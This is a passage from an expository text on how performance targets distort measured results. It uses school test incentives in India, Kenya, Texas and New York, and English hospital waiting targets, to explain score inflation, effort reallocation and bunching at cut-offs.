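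Some of the test questions had appeared on earlier tests, so teachers could have drilled pupils on them. In the second year, pupils in bonus schools did better by 4.3 percentage points on these repeated questions and by 3.9 points on new ones. If drilling on old papers had produced the whole gain, the advantage on new questions would have been close to zero. The tests also contained "conceptual" questions, which tested a familiar skill in a form unlike the textbook exercises. The gain on these did not differ significantly from the gain on routine questions.

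The results by question format are slightly less clear. In mathematics, the advantage was 4.7 points on questions that pupils had to answer in their own words or figures and 4.1 points on multiple-choice questions. In language, it was 2.7 points on the first type and 4.2 points on multiple choice, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. Better multiple-choice technique may therefore explain part of the language gain, but it explains the mathematics gain poorly.

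The researchers also tested science and social studies, which earned no bonus, to see whether the improvement had harmed learning in other subjects. Pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.11 SD higher in science and 0.18 SD higher in social studies. Almost all of this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for the pupils' progress in mathematics and language. Apparently, the bonus schools made no special effort in science, but their pupils could learn more of it because they read better.

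The cause of the improvement was harder to identify. Observers who visited unannounced found teachers absent about as often in bonus schools (25%) as in the others (23%), and saw no difference in how they taught. In interviews, however, 64% of teachers in bonus schools said they had prepared pupils specially for the final tests, against 32% elsewhere. Teachers in bonus schools were also more likely to report giving practice tests (30% against 14%) and holding classes outside school hours (16% against 5%). The practice tests could have been just coaching, so the evidence for real learning comes mainly from the new questions and the unrewarded subjects.

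The trial, however, never gave pupils a stakes-free test of mathematics. The unfamiliar mathematics questions were part of the test that determined the bonus, and the tests without stakes covered other subjects. Muralidharan (2011), in *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay*, later found gains of 0.54 SD in mathematics and 0.35 SD in language among pupils who spent all five years of primary school under the individual bonus, which makes short-lived test technique a less likely explanation.

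### Teacher prizes in Kenya

A Kenyan trial did include a stakes-free test of the rewarded subjects, and the results were much less encouraging. In *Teacher Incentives*, Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied 100 primary schools. A Dutch charity had chosen 50 of them at random for a prize scheme. Teachers could win suits, tea sets or bed linen, worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary, if their school did well or improved on the government's district exams. The charity also gave its own exams in all 100 schools, with no prizes attached.

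By the second year, the prize schools were 0.22 SD ahead on the formula that decided the prizes. About two-thirds of this lead came from persuading more pupils to sit the exam. The formula gave absent pupils 15 in most subjects and zero in English, for an average of about 13. In most subjects, they could have expected 25 from guessing. Pupils who sat the exam averaged 38, so each extra pupil who sat it added about 25 points to the school's total, whether or not that pupil had learned anything new.

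Turnout was 7 percentage points higher in the prize schools, which added 0.07 × 25, or about 1.8 points, to the average. The standard deviation was 12.2 points, so turnout contributed 0.14 SD. Pupils who sat the exam scored about 1.7 points higher, but only 59% of pupils sat it, so better answers added about 1 point, or 0.08 SD.

Pupils in the prize schools who sat the government exam scored 0.14 SD higher on it, which higher turnout does not explain. On the charity's exam, the difference was close to zero (−0.02 SD). The charity's exam that year was mostly fill-in-the-blank, while almost all the government's questions were multiple-choice. Pupils in the prize schools also did relatively better on the few hard multiple-choice questions in the charity's English exam, which suggests that they had learned not to leave such questions unanswered.

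The teachers' behaviour fits this account. They were absent as often as before, about a fifth of the time, but headmasters reported more exam-preparation sessions. Three-quarters of the teachers surveyed said they were setting more homework, yet pupils' reports showed no difference between the two groups of schools. Teachers' reports of what they changed are weaker evidence than changes that somebody else can observe.

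But the evidence for inflation is only suggestive. Chance could produce the gap between 0.14 and −0.02, and the results are compatible with a true gain of 0.1 SD on the charity's exam. Glewwe and colleagues also say they cannot tell why their findings differ from those in India. The countries, tests and rewards all differed. The researchers add that multiple-choice technique could have helped the Indian pupils in unrewarded subjects too.

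### State tests in Texas and Kentucky

Neither trial involved the kind of public pressure that American states put on their schools in the 1990s. The usual second measure for those states is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test taken by samples of pupils. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so the test can cover far more of a subject than one child could manage in a sitting. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, call it "low-stakes, but not no-stakes". It has no consequences for individual pupils or teachers, but the public can see each state's results.

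Students in Texas had to pass the state's own test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS), to graduate from high school, and the results affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Scores rose so quickly that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) checked the rise against the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP).

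Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on NAEP in Texas rose by 0.13 SD for white pupils and 0.15 SD for pupils of colour, about as much as in the country as a whole. On TAAS, the gains for different groups ranged from 0.31 to 0.49 SD. The gap between black and white pupils grew slightly on NAEP but narrowed on TAAS, where it ended up about half as large as on NAEP. Some strong pupils may have reached the top of the TAAS scale, which would have made the gap look smaller than it was. But a ceiling holds scores down, so it cannot explain why TAAS scores rose so much more than NAEP scores.

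Fourth-grade mathematics was the exception. Texas pupils gained between 0.25 and 0.43 SD on NAEP from 1992 to 1996, well above the national improvement, though their TAAS gains from 1994 to 1998 were larger still. NAEP confirmed an unusually large improvement but cast doubt on its reported size. It did not show that TAAS had caused the improvement, since the NAEP period began two years before Texas had fully introduced the test.

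Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Pupils who did well on TAAS mathematics tended to do well on a separate mathematics test, with a correlation of 0.46 (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none). Between school averages on these two tests, the correlation was only 0.02, while school averages on the three other tests had correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 with one another. One would expect this pattern if some schools had prepared for TAAS much more intensively than others. The schools were not a representative sample, though, and with only 20 of them a true correlation of 0.4 could easily have produced a result near zero.

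Rankings of individual teachers also change with the test. Value-added models estimate how much each teacher contributes to pupils' scores. Ho and Polikoff report that estimates from high-stakes tests correlate only weakly with those from low-stakes tests. Score inflation cannot fully explain this, because the estimates also correlate only weakly from one year to the next.

Scores on Kentucky's state test, KIRIS, rose in every subject, with the largest gains in reading and mathematics (White, 1997, *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers*). Glewwe and colleagues cite Koretz's estimate that Kentucky's reward scheme raised scores by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on the test that determined the rewards, but by much less on a test that did not.

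Kentucky also shows that a second measure can itself be questioned. The state's fourth-grade reading score on NAEP rose between 1994 and 1998, but schools had left some pupils with disabilities out of the 1998 test. Hoff (1999) reports in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* that a researcher compared the excluded pupils with similar ones who had taken the state's reading test and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported. In Texas, where exclusions had also grown, Klein and colleagues thought even the modest NAEP gains might be somewhat too high.

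A gap between two tests does not by itself show what caused it. Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) note that state tests and NAEP may diverge because they measure different skills or follow different curricula, or because of teaching to the test, selection of pupils or cheating. Differences in skills or curricula could plausibly explain a small gap, but it is harder to believe that they explain why pupils in Texas gained two or three times as much in fourth-grade reading on one test as on the other.

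### Phelps's objection

Richard Phelps, a critic of Koretz who has worked in test development, thinks stakes are the wrong explanation for the inflation these comparisons show. In *Dan Koretz's Big Con*, he argues that every high-stakes test Koretz has identified as inflated also had lax security. NAEP has low stakes but also tight security, and outsiders give the test. A state test that teachers give to their own pupils differs from it in both stakes and security, so comparing the two cannot show that stakes caused the inflation.

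Phelps's main evidence in *The Source of Lake Wobegon* (2010) comes from John Cannell, a West Virginia physician who found in 1987 that every American state was reporting above-average scores on commercial elementary-school tests. The finding became known as the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average. According to Phelps, all but one of the tests Cannell analysed carried no direct consequences for pupils, teachers or schools. But schools reused the same test papers for years, and teachers could read the questions in advance.

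Phelps also questions whether anyone can validly compare pupils on tests that have no stakes for them. Pupils with nothing to gain may not try, so a flat result on the second test could hide real learning.

Klein and colleagues have a good reply to the objection about effort. Low motivation should be fairly constant from year to year, so it lowers the scores without changing the gain. If poor effort lowers scores by 0.2 SD in both years, a true improvement of 0.3 SD still appears as 0.3 SD. Effort would hide some of the improvement only if it got worse. If it lowered scores by 0.2 SD in the first year and 0.4 SD in the second, the same improvement would appear as only 0.1 SD. This could happen, perhaps as pupils tire of being tested, but a critic would need evidence that it did. The large NAEP gain in fourth-grade mathematics also shows that a low-stakes test can detect improvement.

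The argument about security is stronger and partly right, since leaked questions can inflate scores even when no law rewards or punishes schools. But superintendents used the Lake Wobegon scores to advertise their own success, so they had something to gain, and Cannell counted newspaper coverage as a form of high stakes. The dispute is partly about what "stakes" means. Scores "above average" also don't necessarily indicate inflation. Publishers compared pupils with a group tested years earlier, so every state could exceed the old average if pupils had really improved.

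Teachers can coach pupils without leaked questions, so security is not the whole explanation either. Texas used new TAAS questions every year, but they closely resembled the old ones, which the state had published. Phelps replies that good question-writers are less predictable than this, and that most state tests include at least one question on every published standard. That coverage would protect pupils from losing whole topics, but a teacher could still drill the one form in which a topic usually appears.

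The two trials provide some support for each side. In India, stakes combined with tight security produced gains that carried over to new questions, as Phelps would expect. In Kenya, outside monitors supervised the government exams and a statistical check found little sign of cheating. The gain was still concentrated on the rewarded exam, although that result is imprecise.

A direct test would vary stakes and security separately. Researchers could attach rewards to results in a random half of schools, send outside invigilators to a random half of each group, and give every school the same second test. If inflation appeared only where security was lax, Phelps would be right. If it also appeared in secure schools with rewards, tighter security would not be enough to prevent it.

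Answers to individual questions would help to separate the explanations further, especially if researchers also paid a random half of pupils for correct answers on the second test, in both years, to make them try. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of gains:

| Explanation of the gain on the rewarded test | Reused questions | New questions in the usual format | Second test, unpaid pupils | Second test, paid pupils |
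|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked questions | Gain | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Coaching on the usual format | Gain | Gain | Little gain | Little gain |
| Real learning, hidden by falling effort | Gain | Gain | Little gain | Gain |
| Real learning, with steady effort | Gain | Gain | Gain | Gain |

Koretz and McCaffrey (2005), in *Using IRT DIF Methods to Evaluate the Validity of Score Gains*, explored a related approach that needs no new experiment. They searched NAEP mathematics results from 1990 to 2000 for questions that had become unusually easy or hard for pupils in one state compared with pupils elsewhere. A gain confined to a few kinds of question would suggest narrow preparation, while a gain across all kinds would look more like learning.

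### Hospital waits in England and Scotland

Health services rarely have anything like NAEP. To judge whether England's waiting-time targets worked, Propper, Sutton and colleagues' *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008) compared England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but did not adopt the English regime. Both governments greatly increased health spending and set similar goals, according to the London School of Economics' *Using targets and incentives to improve the quality of public services*, but only England threatened managers with dismissal for missing them.

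The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in one place from the change in the other. In an invented example, the share of patients on the list who had waited more than six months falls 13 points in England, from 25% to 12%, and 6 points in Scotland, from 18% to 12%. If extra money and other shared causes would have produced the same 6-point fall in England, the targets account for the remaining 7. The health research organisation OHE (2016) puts the actual effect at about 6 or 7 points. Propper and colleagues found effects of different sizes in published and unpublished data, but both showed a fall in England relative to Scotland.

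The comparison with Scotland shows that the targets changed recorded waits, but it is not a second measure, because English hospitals still kept the English records. Other evidence is needed to show whether patients benefited. The University of Bristol's *Do Waiting time targets work?* reports that waits too short to be covered by the targets also fell, which suggests that hospitals were not simply moving patients across the cut-off. OHE adds that a follow-up study of death rates and readmissions found no loss of quality. Both results favour real improvement, though deaths and readmissions would miss much of what patients might have lost, such as the follow-up eye appointments in Bristol.

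Total time in hospital care would be a better check, because it includes the period before a patient joins the official list. If the time spent having tests rises from 10 weeks to 20 and the time on the list falls from 20 weeks to 10, the official wait halves but treatment comes no sooner. Something like this may have happened in England between 2006 and 2009. Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014) quotes research by Marques and colleagues, who found that official waits fell sharply in those years while total waiting time did not. Patients with shorter official waits had spent longer in the "work-up" period beforehand. Those years came after the first fall in English waits, so the finding does not show that the earlier improvement was false.

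## Effort moved from unmeasured to measured work

A hospital that shortens its official waiting list may have done so by moving staff from other work, and any loss then falls on patients whose care isn't measured. Economists can explain precisely why an honest worker would shift effort this way.

### Why a reward for one task weakens another

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, set out to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage with no bonus, even when they have good measures of output. Most earlier theory had treated a job as a single task. Paying for results makes people work harder at that task, but exposes them to risk when luck affects the results. That trade-off could not explain why fixed wages were so common even where output was well measured.

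Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation is that most jobs consist of several tasks that take time from one another. A teacher may be responsible for basic skills, which a standardised exam can test, and for curiosity and clear writing, which it mostly can't. A bonus for exam results makes an hour spent on basic skills more rewarding than an hour spent on anything else. The bonus therefore affects what the teacher works on as well as how hard they work.

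In the model, a worker divides attention among tasks and will do a certain amount of work willingly, but needs a reason to do more. The employer sees a measure *x* of some of the tasks and pays a wage of α*x* + β, where β is a fixed sum and α is the reward for each unit of *x*. One of the examples is a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done with no care at all is worth nothing. The owner has three options:

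- If α is positive, an hour spent on speed earns money and an hour spent on care earns none. The builder spends every hour on speed, and the job is worthless.
- If α is negative, the builder loses money by being punctual, so neglects punctuality and does less work overall.
- If α is zero, the builder gains nothing by favouring either task, and will divide the willing hours however the owner asks.

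The best contract is therefore a fixed wage, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

This result depends on the strong assumptions that the builder would do some work for a fixed wage and that care is essential. If care were useful but not essential, some reward for speed might be worthwhile. The result also assumes that the two tasks compete. If working on one made the other easier, a larger bonus would be better in the model. One task may have helped the other in the Indian bonus schools, where pupils seem to have learned more science because they read better. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude more generally that the harder a task is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for any other task that competes with it.

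An employer can also separate the tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it can be best to give one person the easily measured work, with strong rewards, and another person the rest. They also point to fast-food chains, where franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus. A franchisee has a reason to look after the restaurant because they own its future earnings, but a salaried manager with a large sales bonus might let it run down. The companies' choice of contracts fits the theory but doesn't show that anyone moved effort to measured work.

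### A worker with 100 hours

An example shows why shifting effort can do either harm or good. A worker has 100 hours to divide between measured and unmeasured work. The output of each kind is 10 times the square root of the hours spent on it, so the first hour adds 10 units and the hundredth adds only about half a unit. The reported figure covers only the measured work.

| Hours on measured / unmeasured work | Reported figure | Unmeasured output | Total value if both count equally | Total value if measured work counts three times as much |
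|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 141.4 | 282.8 |
| 90 / 10 | 94.9 | 31.6 | 126.5 | 316.2 |
| 100 / 0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 300.0 |

Changing the split of hours between measured and unmeasured work from 50/50 to 90/10 raises the reported figure by about a third. If the two kinds of work are equally valuable, the change lowers total value from 141.4 to 126.5. If a unit of measured work is worth three times as much as a unit of unmeasured work, the change raises total value from 282.8 to 316.2, and 90/10 is the best possible split. The change breaks even when a unit of measured work is worth about 1.6 times as much.

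A worker whose pay depends only on the reported figure has no reason to stop at 90/10. Moving to 100/0 raises the figure again but lowers total value under both sets of weights.

The worker behaves identically in both versions, and the outsider sees the same rise from 70.7 to 94.9. Whether the shift was harmful depends on the weights, which come from a judgement about what the work is for and can't be derived from data about hours or output. A second measure of the same work would only confirm the whole gain.

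The same rise could have come from extra resources. If the employer had paid for another 40 hours and put them all into measured work, the split would be 90/50. The reported figure would still be 94.9, but the unmeasured work would have lost no hours, and total value with equal weights would be 165.6. An outsider therefore needs to know whether the budget or the staff grew before concluding that the gain took effort away from unmeasured work.

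### Reallocation and coaching

Reallocation, the school equivalent of moving effort from a 50/50 split to 90/10, produces real gains in the tested skill, but coaching can make even those gains look larger than they are. Koretz cites a commercial test-preparation manual that advises pupils to eliminate wrong answers because this is often easier than finding the right one. On a test of 40 questions with four options each, a pupil who guesses blindly can expect 10 correct answers, while one who has learned to spot two implausible options in every question can expect 20.

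Reallocation and coaching also differ in how they affect total value. Suppose the worker with 100 hours starts from a 50/50 split, then moves 10 hours from unmeasured work to tricks that raise the reported figure but produce nothing. Total value falls by about 7.5, from 141.4 to 134.0 with equal weights and from 282.8 to 275.4 with the measured work weighted three to one. Reallocation can be worthwhile if the measured work is important enough, but pure coaching is a loss under any weights, apart from the small amount that familiarises people with the test and makes their scores more accurate.

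Studies of test preparation often mix the two. Hao, Baird and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Test Preparation on Performance of Large-Scale Educational Tests*, combined 28 experimental and quasi-experimental studies and found that preparation raised scores by an average of 0.26 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.42. Their definition of preparation covers anything done specifically to raise a score, including teaching the subject. They describe four explanations for such gains, drawn from earlier work:

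1. Pupils become familiar with the layout of the test and stop losing marks to confusion.
2. They get better at guessing and eliminating answers.
3. They learn material or skills that the test covers.
4. They improve in general abilities that would also help them elsewhere.

An average gain of 0.26 could come from any mixture of these. A reader would want to know how much of it remains when the questions change. Hao and colleagues cite a 1984 review of 40 studies on practice tests, in which practising on a form identical to the final test raised scores by 0.42 standard deviations and practising on a different form raised them by 0.23. If the studies were otherwise comparable, nearly half the gain disappeared when the questions changed. They also cite a study of the College English Test in which drilling was associated with a gain of 0.27 standard deviations and developing general language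 skills had no effect on scores, which gives students in that position a good reason to drill even if they would rather learn English.

### Predictable questions in three states

Teachers can reallocate time only if they can guess what the test will cover. In *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era* (2014), Jennifer Jennings and Jonathan Bearak examined how easy the content was to predict, using results for individual questions on the mathematics and English tests of New York, Texas and Massachusetts. NCLB stands for No Child Left Behind, the American law that required states to test pupils every year and penalised schools with poor results.

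The method relies on the published standards, the lists of skills each state expects pupils to learn. Each test question belongs to a standard, so the researchers could calculate each standard's share of the points in previous years. They then checked whether pupils did better on questions from standards that had carried more points.

The tests were predictable. Some standards appeared repeatedly, others never appeared, and a few typically accounted for a large share of the points. Pupils did better on questions from the frequently tested standards, which suggests that teachers had concentrated on them.

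Other explanations are possible. States may test some skills often because everyone considers them central, and teachers would then have spent more time on them anyway. Frequently tested skills may also be easier. Stronger evidence would come from following one skill as its share of the points changed. If pupils' performance on ratios rose after ratios became a regular topic, and fell after the state stopped testing them, the importance or difficulty of ratios could not easily explain both changes.

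Better answers on predictable topics also do not show whether pupils spent more time on ratios or memorised the usual wording of ratio questions. They do not show what happened to the standards the state never tested, either.

### Follow-up appointments at Bristol Eye Hospital

The harm from shifting effort is easiest to see when the neglected work prevents irreversible damage. Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new patients by delaying follow-ups, which caused a lot of harm because glaucoma gradually damages the optic nerve. Doctors cannot restore lost sight, but they can often slow the damage, though only if they see the patient regularly.

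The clinical director, Richard Harrad, described the delays to a parliamentary committee. According to BBC News' *Targets blamed for blindness* (2003), the hospital was cancelling more than 1,000 appointments a month, and some patients had waited 20 months past their planned date. Most of the 25 patients who lost vision had glaucoma or diabetes. One was an elderly deaf woman who became totally blind while the hospital repeatedly postponed her appointment.

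The figure of 25 came from the hospital's clinical incident forms, and Bevan and Hood think it is probably too low. Newspapers, however, exaggerated the number. In a debate recorded in Hansard (2004), the committee's chairman, Tony Wright, complained that it had grown from tens to hundreds as the story spread, and then to thousands in *The Sun*.

A full account of this shift would include any new patients who kept their sight because they saw a doctor sooner. But it is fairly clear that follow-up patients had more to lose from delay. They already had a diagnosis, and many had a disease that would get worse without treatment, while new patients included people with minor complaints. The target gave priority by type of appointment, although the Department of Health's stated policy was to put clinical need first.

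It is harder to say how much of the delay the target caused. Harrad told the BBC that targets were "not in themselves a bad thing" but objected that they had come with no extra resources. The trust that ran the hospital called the competing demands "a difficult balancing act". Eye clinics can also fall behind simply because they have too many patients. The Royal College of Ophthalmologists' *BOSU report shows patients losing sight to follow-up appointment delays* describes a later UK-wide study of eye consultants, which found that up to 22 patients a month may be losing vision because of health service delays. The college attributes the delays to growing demand and a lack of capacity.

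Both explanations can be true, because a shortage means somebody has to wait and the target influences who. A committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, similarly said that targets in Wales appeared to have made first appointments the "prime focus" regardless of clinical need or risk.

### Shorter waits and readmissions

Bristol shows that a shift can cause serious harm, but one hospital cannot show how common such shifts were. In *Performance Management Strategy*, Shimaa Elkomy and Graham Cookson (2018) looked for signs of them in data on 161 English hospital trusts from 2010/11 to 2013/14. Trusts with shorter average waits had significantly more patients return to hospital within 28 days of discharge, which the researchers interpret as output distortion. But patients at these trusts also reported larger improvements in their health.

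OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, a summary from the research organisation Cookson was about to lead, suggests how both could be true. Two hospitals could shorten their official waits by the same amount in different ways. One might become more efficient, for instance by moving operations to day surgery, which would benefit its patients. The other might free beds by sending people home too early, and some of them would come back.

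The readmission finding is weaker evidence than it first appears. It is an association across trusts that all faced the same national targets, so it does not show what would have happened without the targets. Trusts with short waits may also treat different kinds of patients. And a hospital that keeps more of its frail patients alive will discharge more people who are likely to need readmission.

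Comparing England with Scotland, which lacked the targets, is more informative. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) did this again in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, this time looking for diverted effort. The targets cut the average English wait by 13 days. Hospitals treated more non-emergency patients, with no apparent reduction in emergency care and no decline in the quality measures they examined, some of which improved. The researchers found that hospitals had taken some patients off their waiting lists, temporarily or permanently, but concluded that this had not harmed those patients' health.

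In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman (2009) were equally favourable about the four-hour target for emergency departments. They found large improvements across all 155 hospital trusts between 2003 and 2006, and no evidence of the harmful side effects critics had predicted.

These results make it unlikely that English hospitals met their targets mainly by neglecting the other work the researchers could measure. They are also consistent with the theory, because health spending was rising quickly and hospitals with more staff did not have to take as many hours from other work. But some of the checks were not very sensitive. As Propper and colleagues note, hospitals have little control over how many people arrive as emergencies, so a stable number of emergency patients is weak evidence of how much attention each one received.

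### Finding the neglected work

To detect a shift, an outsider needs data on the work that lost effort, which the report on the target rarely includes. They can look at work that uses the same people, rooms or hours as the measured work. For an eye clinic, the relevant data are the number of follow-up appointments each month and how late each one is compared with the date the doctor chose. If a clinic with the same staff sees 300 more new patients a month and 300 fewer follow-up patients, it has fairly clearly moved effort from follow-ups to new patients.

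A fall in follow-up appointments is not enough to show harm, because doctors may have rightly stopped recalling patients with stable eyes. If so, the remaining patients should be seeing a doctor on time, and reports of preventable sight loss should not be rising. The evidence of harm is much stronger if delays and injuries are also increasing. It is stronger still if the fall began when the target was introduced and did not occur at similar clinics without a target.

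Overall ratings are a poor substitute for this kind of detail. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its adult intensive care, so patients could not use the stars to judge that care. The finding does not show that hospitals took effort away from intensive care. Good managers may improve everything while others sacrifice unmeasured care to win stars, and these effects could cancel out across the country.

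In schools, a shift of effort shows up as uneven gains across skills. Suppose that over three years pupils improve by eight percentage points on skills that appear in every state test and by one point on skills that appear occasionally, while a separate exam shows a three-point fall on skills the state never tests. Teachers have probably moved time towards the skills that are always tested. An even gain would suggest better teaching, more teaching time or more resources.

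Some neglected work leaves no record. A school does not normally count how often its teachers encourage curiosity, so there may be no earlier figure to compare with. Koretz advises people judging a school to visit it. If pupils have high mathematics scores but are plainly bored in the lessons, he would give the scores less credit, because an aversion to the subject will harm those pupils later.

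## Cut-offs and rising targets: threshold and ratchet effects

A hospital can also move effort from one measured patient to another. Most targets count only whether a case meets a threshold. Under a four-hour emergency department target, two patients who receive the same care are counted differently if one leaves after 239 minutes and the other after 241. Staff therefore gain most by attending to patients who would otherwise narrowly miss the target. Next year's target may also depend on this year's result, which gives managers a reason not to exceed this year's target by much.

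### Why near-misses repay effort

Suppose a teacher has three pupils who would score 40, 62 and 85 in an exam with a pass mark of 65, and each hour of extra tuition raises a pupil's score by one point. Three hours with the middle pupil would produce an extra pass. The same three hours would take the weakest pupil to 43 or the strongest to 88, without changing the pass rate. The strongest pupil could even lose 20 points and still pass. A school judged by its average score instead of its pass rate would have no reason to favour the middle pupil, because three hours with any of the pupils would raise the average by one point.

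*The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) cites research by Neal and Schanzenbach showing that test-based accountability leads some teachers to concentrate on pupils near a threshold. Those pupils may really learn more, but their classmates get less of the teacher's time.

Targets for public services often have two cut-offs, one for each case and one for the organisation. The English ambulance target requires services to reach 75% of calls within eight minutes. The eight-minute limit makes it more worthwhile to hurry to some calls than to others. The 75% requirement affects whether a service hurries at all, since a service at 40% may think the target is out of reach and one at 80% has already met it.

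### How to estimate bunching

*Bunching* means that more cases fall just on the rewarded side of a cut-off than a smooth distribution would give. In a large exam, about as many pupils should score 64 as 65. If far more score 65, something happened at the pass mark. Economists estimate how much in four steps:

1. Count the cases at each value, such as each exam score.
2. Mark off a window around the cut-off that covers the values people could plausibly have changed.
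3. Fit a smooth curve to the counts outside the window and extend it across the window. The curve estimates what the counts would have been if nobody had responded to the cut-off.
4. Add up the excess over the curve on the rewarded side and the deficit on the other side.

If people moved cases across the cut-off, the excess at or just above it should be about equal to the deficit just below it. Suppose 3,000 pupils sit an exam with a pass mark of 65, and the curve predicts 100 pupils at each score from 60 to 65. If 60 pupils get each score from 60 to 64 and 300 get exactly 65, the deficit is 5 × 40 = 200 and the excess is 300 − 100 = 200. So 200 of the 500 expected near-misses ended up at the pass mark, which is 40% of the near-misses and 6.7% of everyone who sat the exam.

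Scores can bunch just above a cut-off even when markers haven't altered them, for example if pupils can resit an exam until they pass and then stop. Dee and colleagues therefore used each pupil's first attempt. The result also depends on the range of scores around the cut-off that is left out when fitting the curve meant to represent unaltered scores. If that range is too narrow, altered scores influence the curve.

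A bunching estimate measures only the response at the cut-off, so it misses changes that affect everyone equally. If every marker added two points to every paper, the whole curve would move to the right without a spike. A hospital that treated all its patients 20 minutes faster would also move its whole curve. A target may therefore have improved or corrupted the figures much more widely than the estimate shows.

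### What a spike can mean

The number of ambulance calls normally falls gradually with each minute beyond the most common response time. Bevan and Hood contrast this pattern with the "corrected" records, which have a spike at eight minutes, apparently made up of calls that really took between eight and nine.

Faster driving is a poor explanation for such a narrow spike. Crews trying to beat the limit would arrive after seven minutes on some calls and seven and a half on others, because they can't control the traffic. In other services, though, staff have more control over timing, and a spike can have several causes.

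| What happened | Effect on the distribution | What else an outsider should find |
|---|---|---|
| Staff hurried the near-misses | Too many cases just inside the limit, too few just outside | Treatment or results changed for those cases |
| Markers were lenient with near-misses | Too many scores at the pass mark, too few just below | The spike disappears when strangers mark the papers |
| Someone altered the records | Too many cases just inside the limit, often in a narrow spike | Independent records disagree, and treatment did not change |
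| Everyone became faster or better | The whole curve moves, with no spike | Results improved far from the cut-off too |

### Lenient marking in New York

The Regents exams are high-school exit exams in New York State, scored from 0 to 100. In the period Dee and colleagues studied, pupils needed at least 65 in five core subjects for a Regents diploma. A score of 55 was enough for a lesser diploma until the state phased it out for most pupils. Teachers at the pupils' own school marked the papers. In mathematics and science, they had to re-mark any paper that first scored between 60 and 64.

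Dee and colleagues applied the bunching method to about 1.6 million core exams taken in New York City between 2004 and 2010. They estimate that teachers inflated 43.9% of scores near the cut-offs, or about 6% of all scores.

Pupils could not have produced this pattern by aiming for 65, because only the markers had the chart that converted raw marks into final scores. The pattern also doesn't look like the honest correction of mistakes. A second marker looking for errors would find some papers that deserved 66 or 67, but in mathematics and science almost all the excess was at exactly 55 and 65. Pupils in grades three to eight also took tests with important cut-offs, but the state marked those tests centrally, and the scores showed no jump.

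The strongest evidence came from changes in who marked the papers. After newspapers reported the pattern in February 2011, the state told schools to stop re-marking papers that fell just short. In 2012, some of the city's schools joined a pilot in which teachers from other schools marked their papers at central sites. By June 2013, every school used central marking. The table gives the estimated share of scores near the 65 cut-off that teachers had inflated.

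| June exams | Pilot schools | Other schools | Marking arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 73.2% | 62.4% | Schools mark and re-mark their own papers |
| 2011 | 17.2% | 13.0% | Schools mark their own papers once |
| 2012 | 0.4% | 12.3% | Central marking in pilot schools only |
| 2013 | About zero | About zero | Central marking everywhere |

The spike disappeared in the pilot schools a year before it disappeared elsewhere, which a sudden change in the pupils' ability could not explain. The ban on re-marking removed most of the inflation, but some teachers evidently still gave a few extra points when they first marked a paper.

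Whether this was gaming or falsification depends on the exam. An essay mark depends partly on judgement, so a generous marker might stay within the marking guide. But the June 2001 chemistry exam was entirely multiple-choice, and its scores still jumped at 55 and 65, though less than those of similar exams. Markers have no discretion over multiple-choice answers, so at least some of these scores were probably false.

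Pressure on the schools does not appear to explain the inflation. Teachers inflated an estimated 60.0% of scores near the cut-offs in 2001 and 2002, before federal and city rules began to penalise schools for poor Regents results, and 42.4% between 2008 and 2010, when both sets of rules were in force. The city also ran a randomised trial in which staff bonuses depended partly on these exams. The inflated share was 41.3% in the bonus schools and 44.2% in the others.

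Dee and colleagues conclude that many teachers wanted to spare pupils the consequences of narrowly failing. The practice was common everywhere, but its rate ranged from 24% of near-miss scores at the school at the 10th percentile to 56% at the 90th. It persisted more strongly in departments that kept the same teachers. Campbell's law still applies in one respect, since the score decided whether a pupil could graduate. But anyone who looked for inflation only in schools under threat would have missed much of it.

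The extra points helped some pupils and harmed others. Dee and colleagues found that having a score inflated raised a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of taking advanced coursework by about 10. Once the inflation stopped, most of the pupils who narrowly failed as a result retook the exam within two years, and some eventually scored 75 or more. Those pupils had apparently learned material that an inflated pass would have let them skip.

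### Four hours in emergency departments

Departures from English emergency departments also spike just before the four-hour target, but most of the spike seems to be patients who really did leave sooner. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, estimate that the target shortened affected patients' stays by 21 minutes and led doctors to test and admit more of them. They also find 14% fewer deaths within 30 days.

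Gruber and colleagues studied 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. Hospitals then had to deal with 95% of patients within four hours, and the government fined those that fell short. The researchers fitted a curve to waits shorter than 180 minutes or longer than 400, then used it to estimate how long the other patients would have waited without the target. The target cut waits by an average of 59 minutes for patients who would otherwise have stayed longer than four hours but were dealt with in time.

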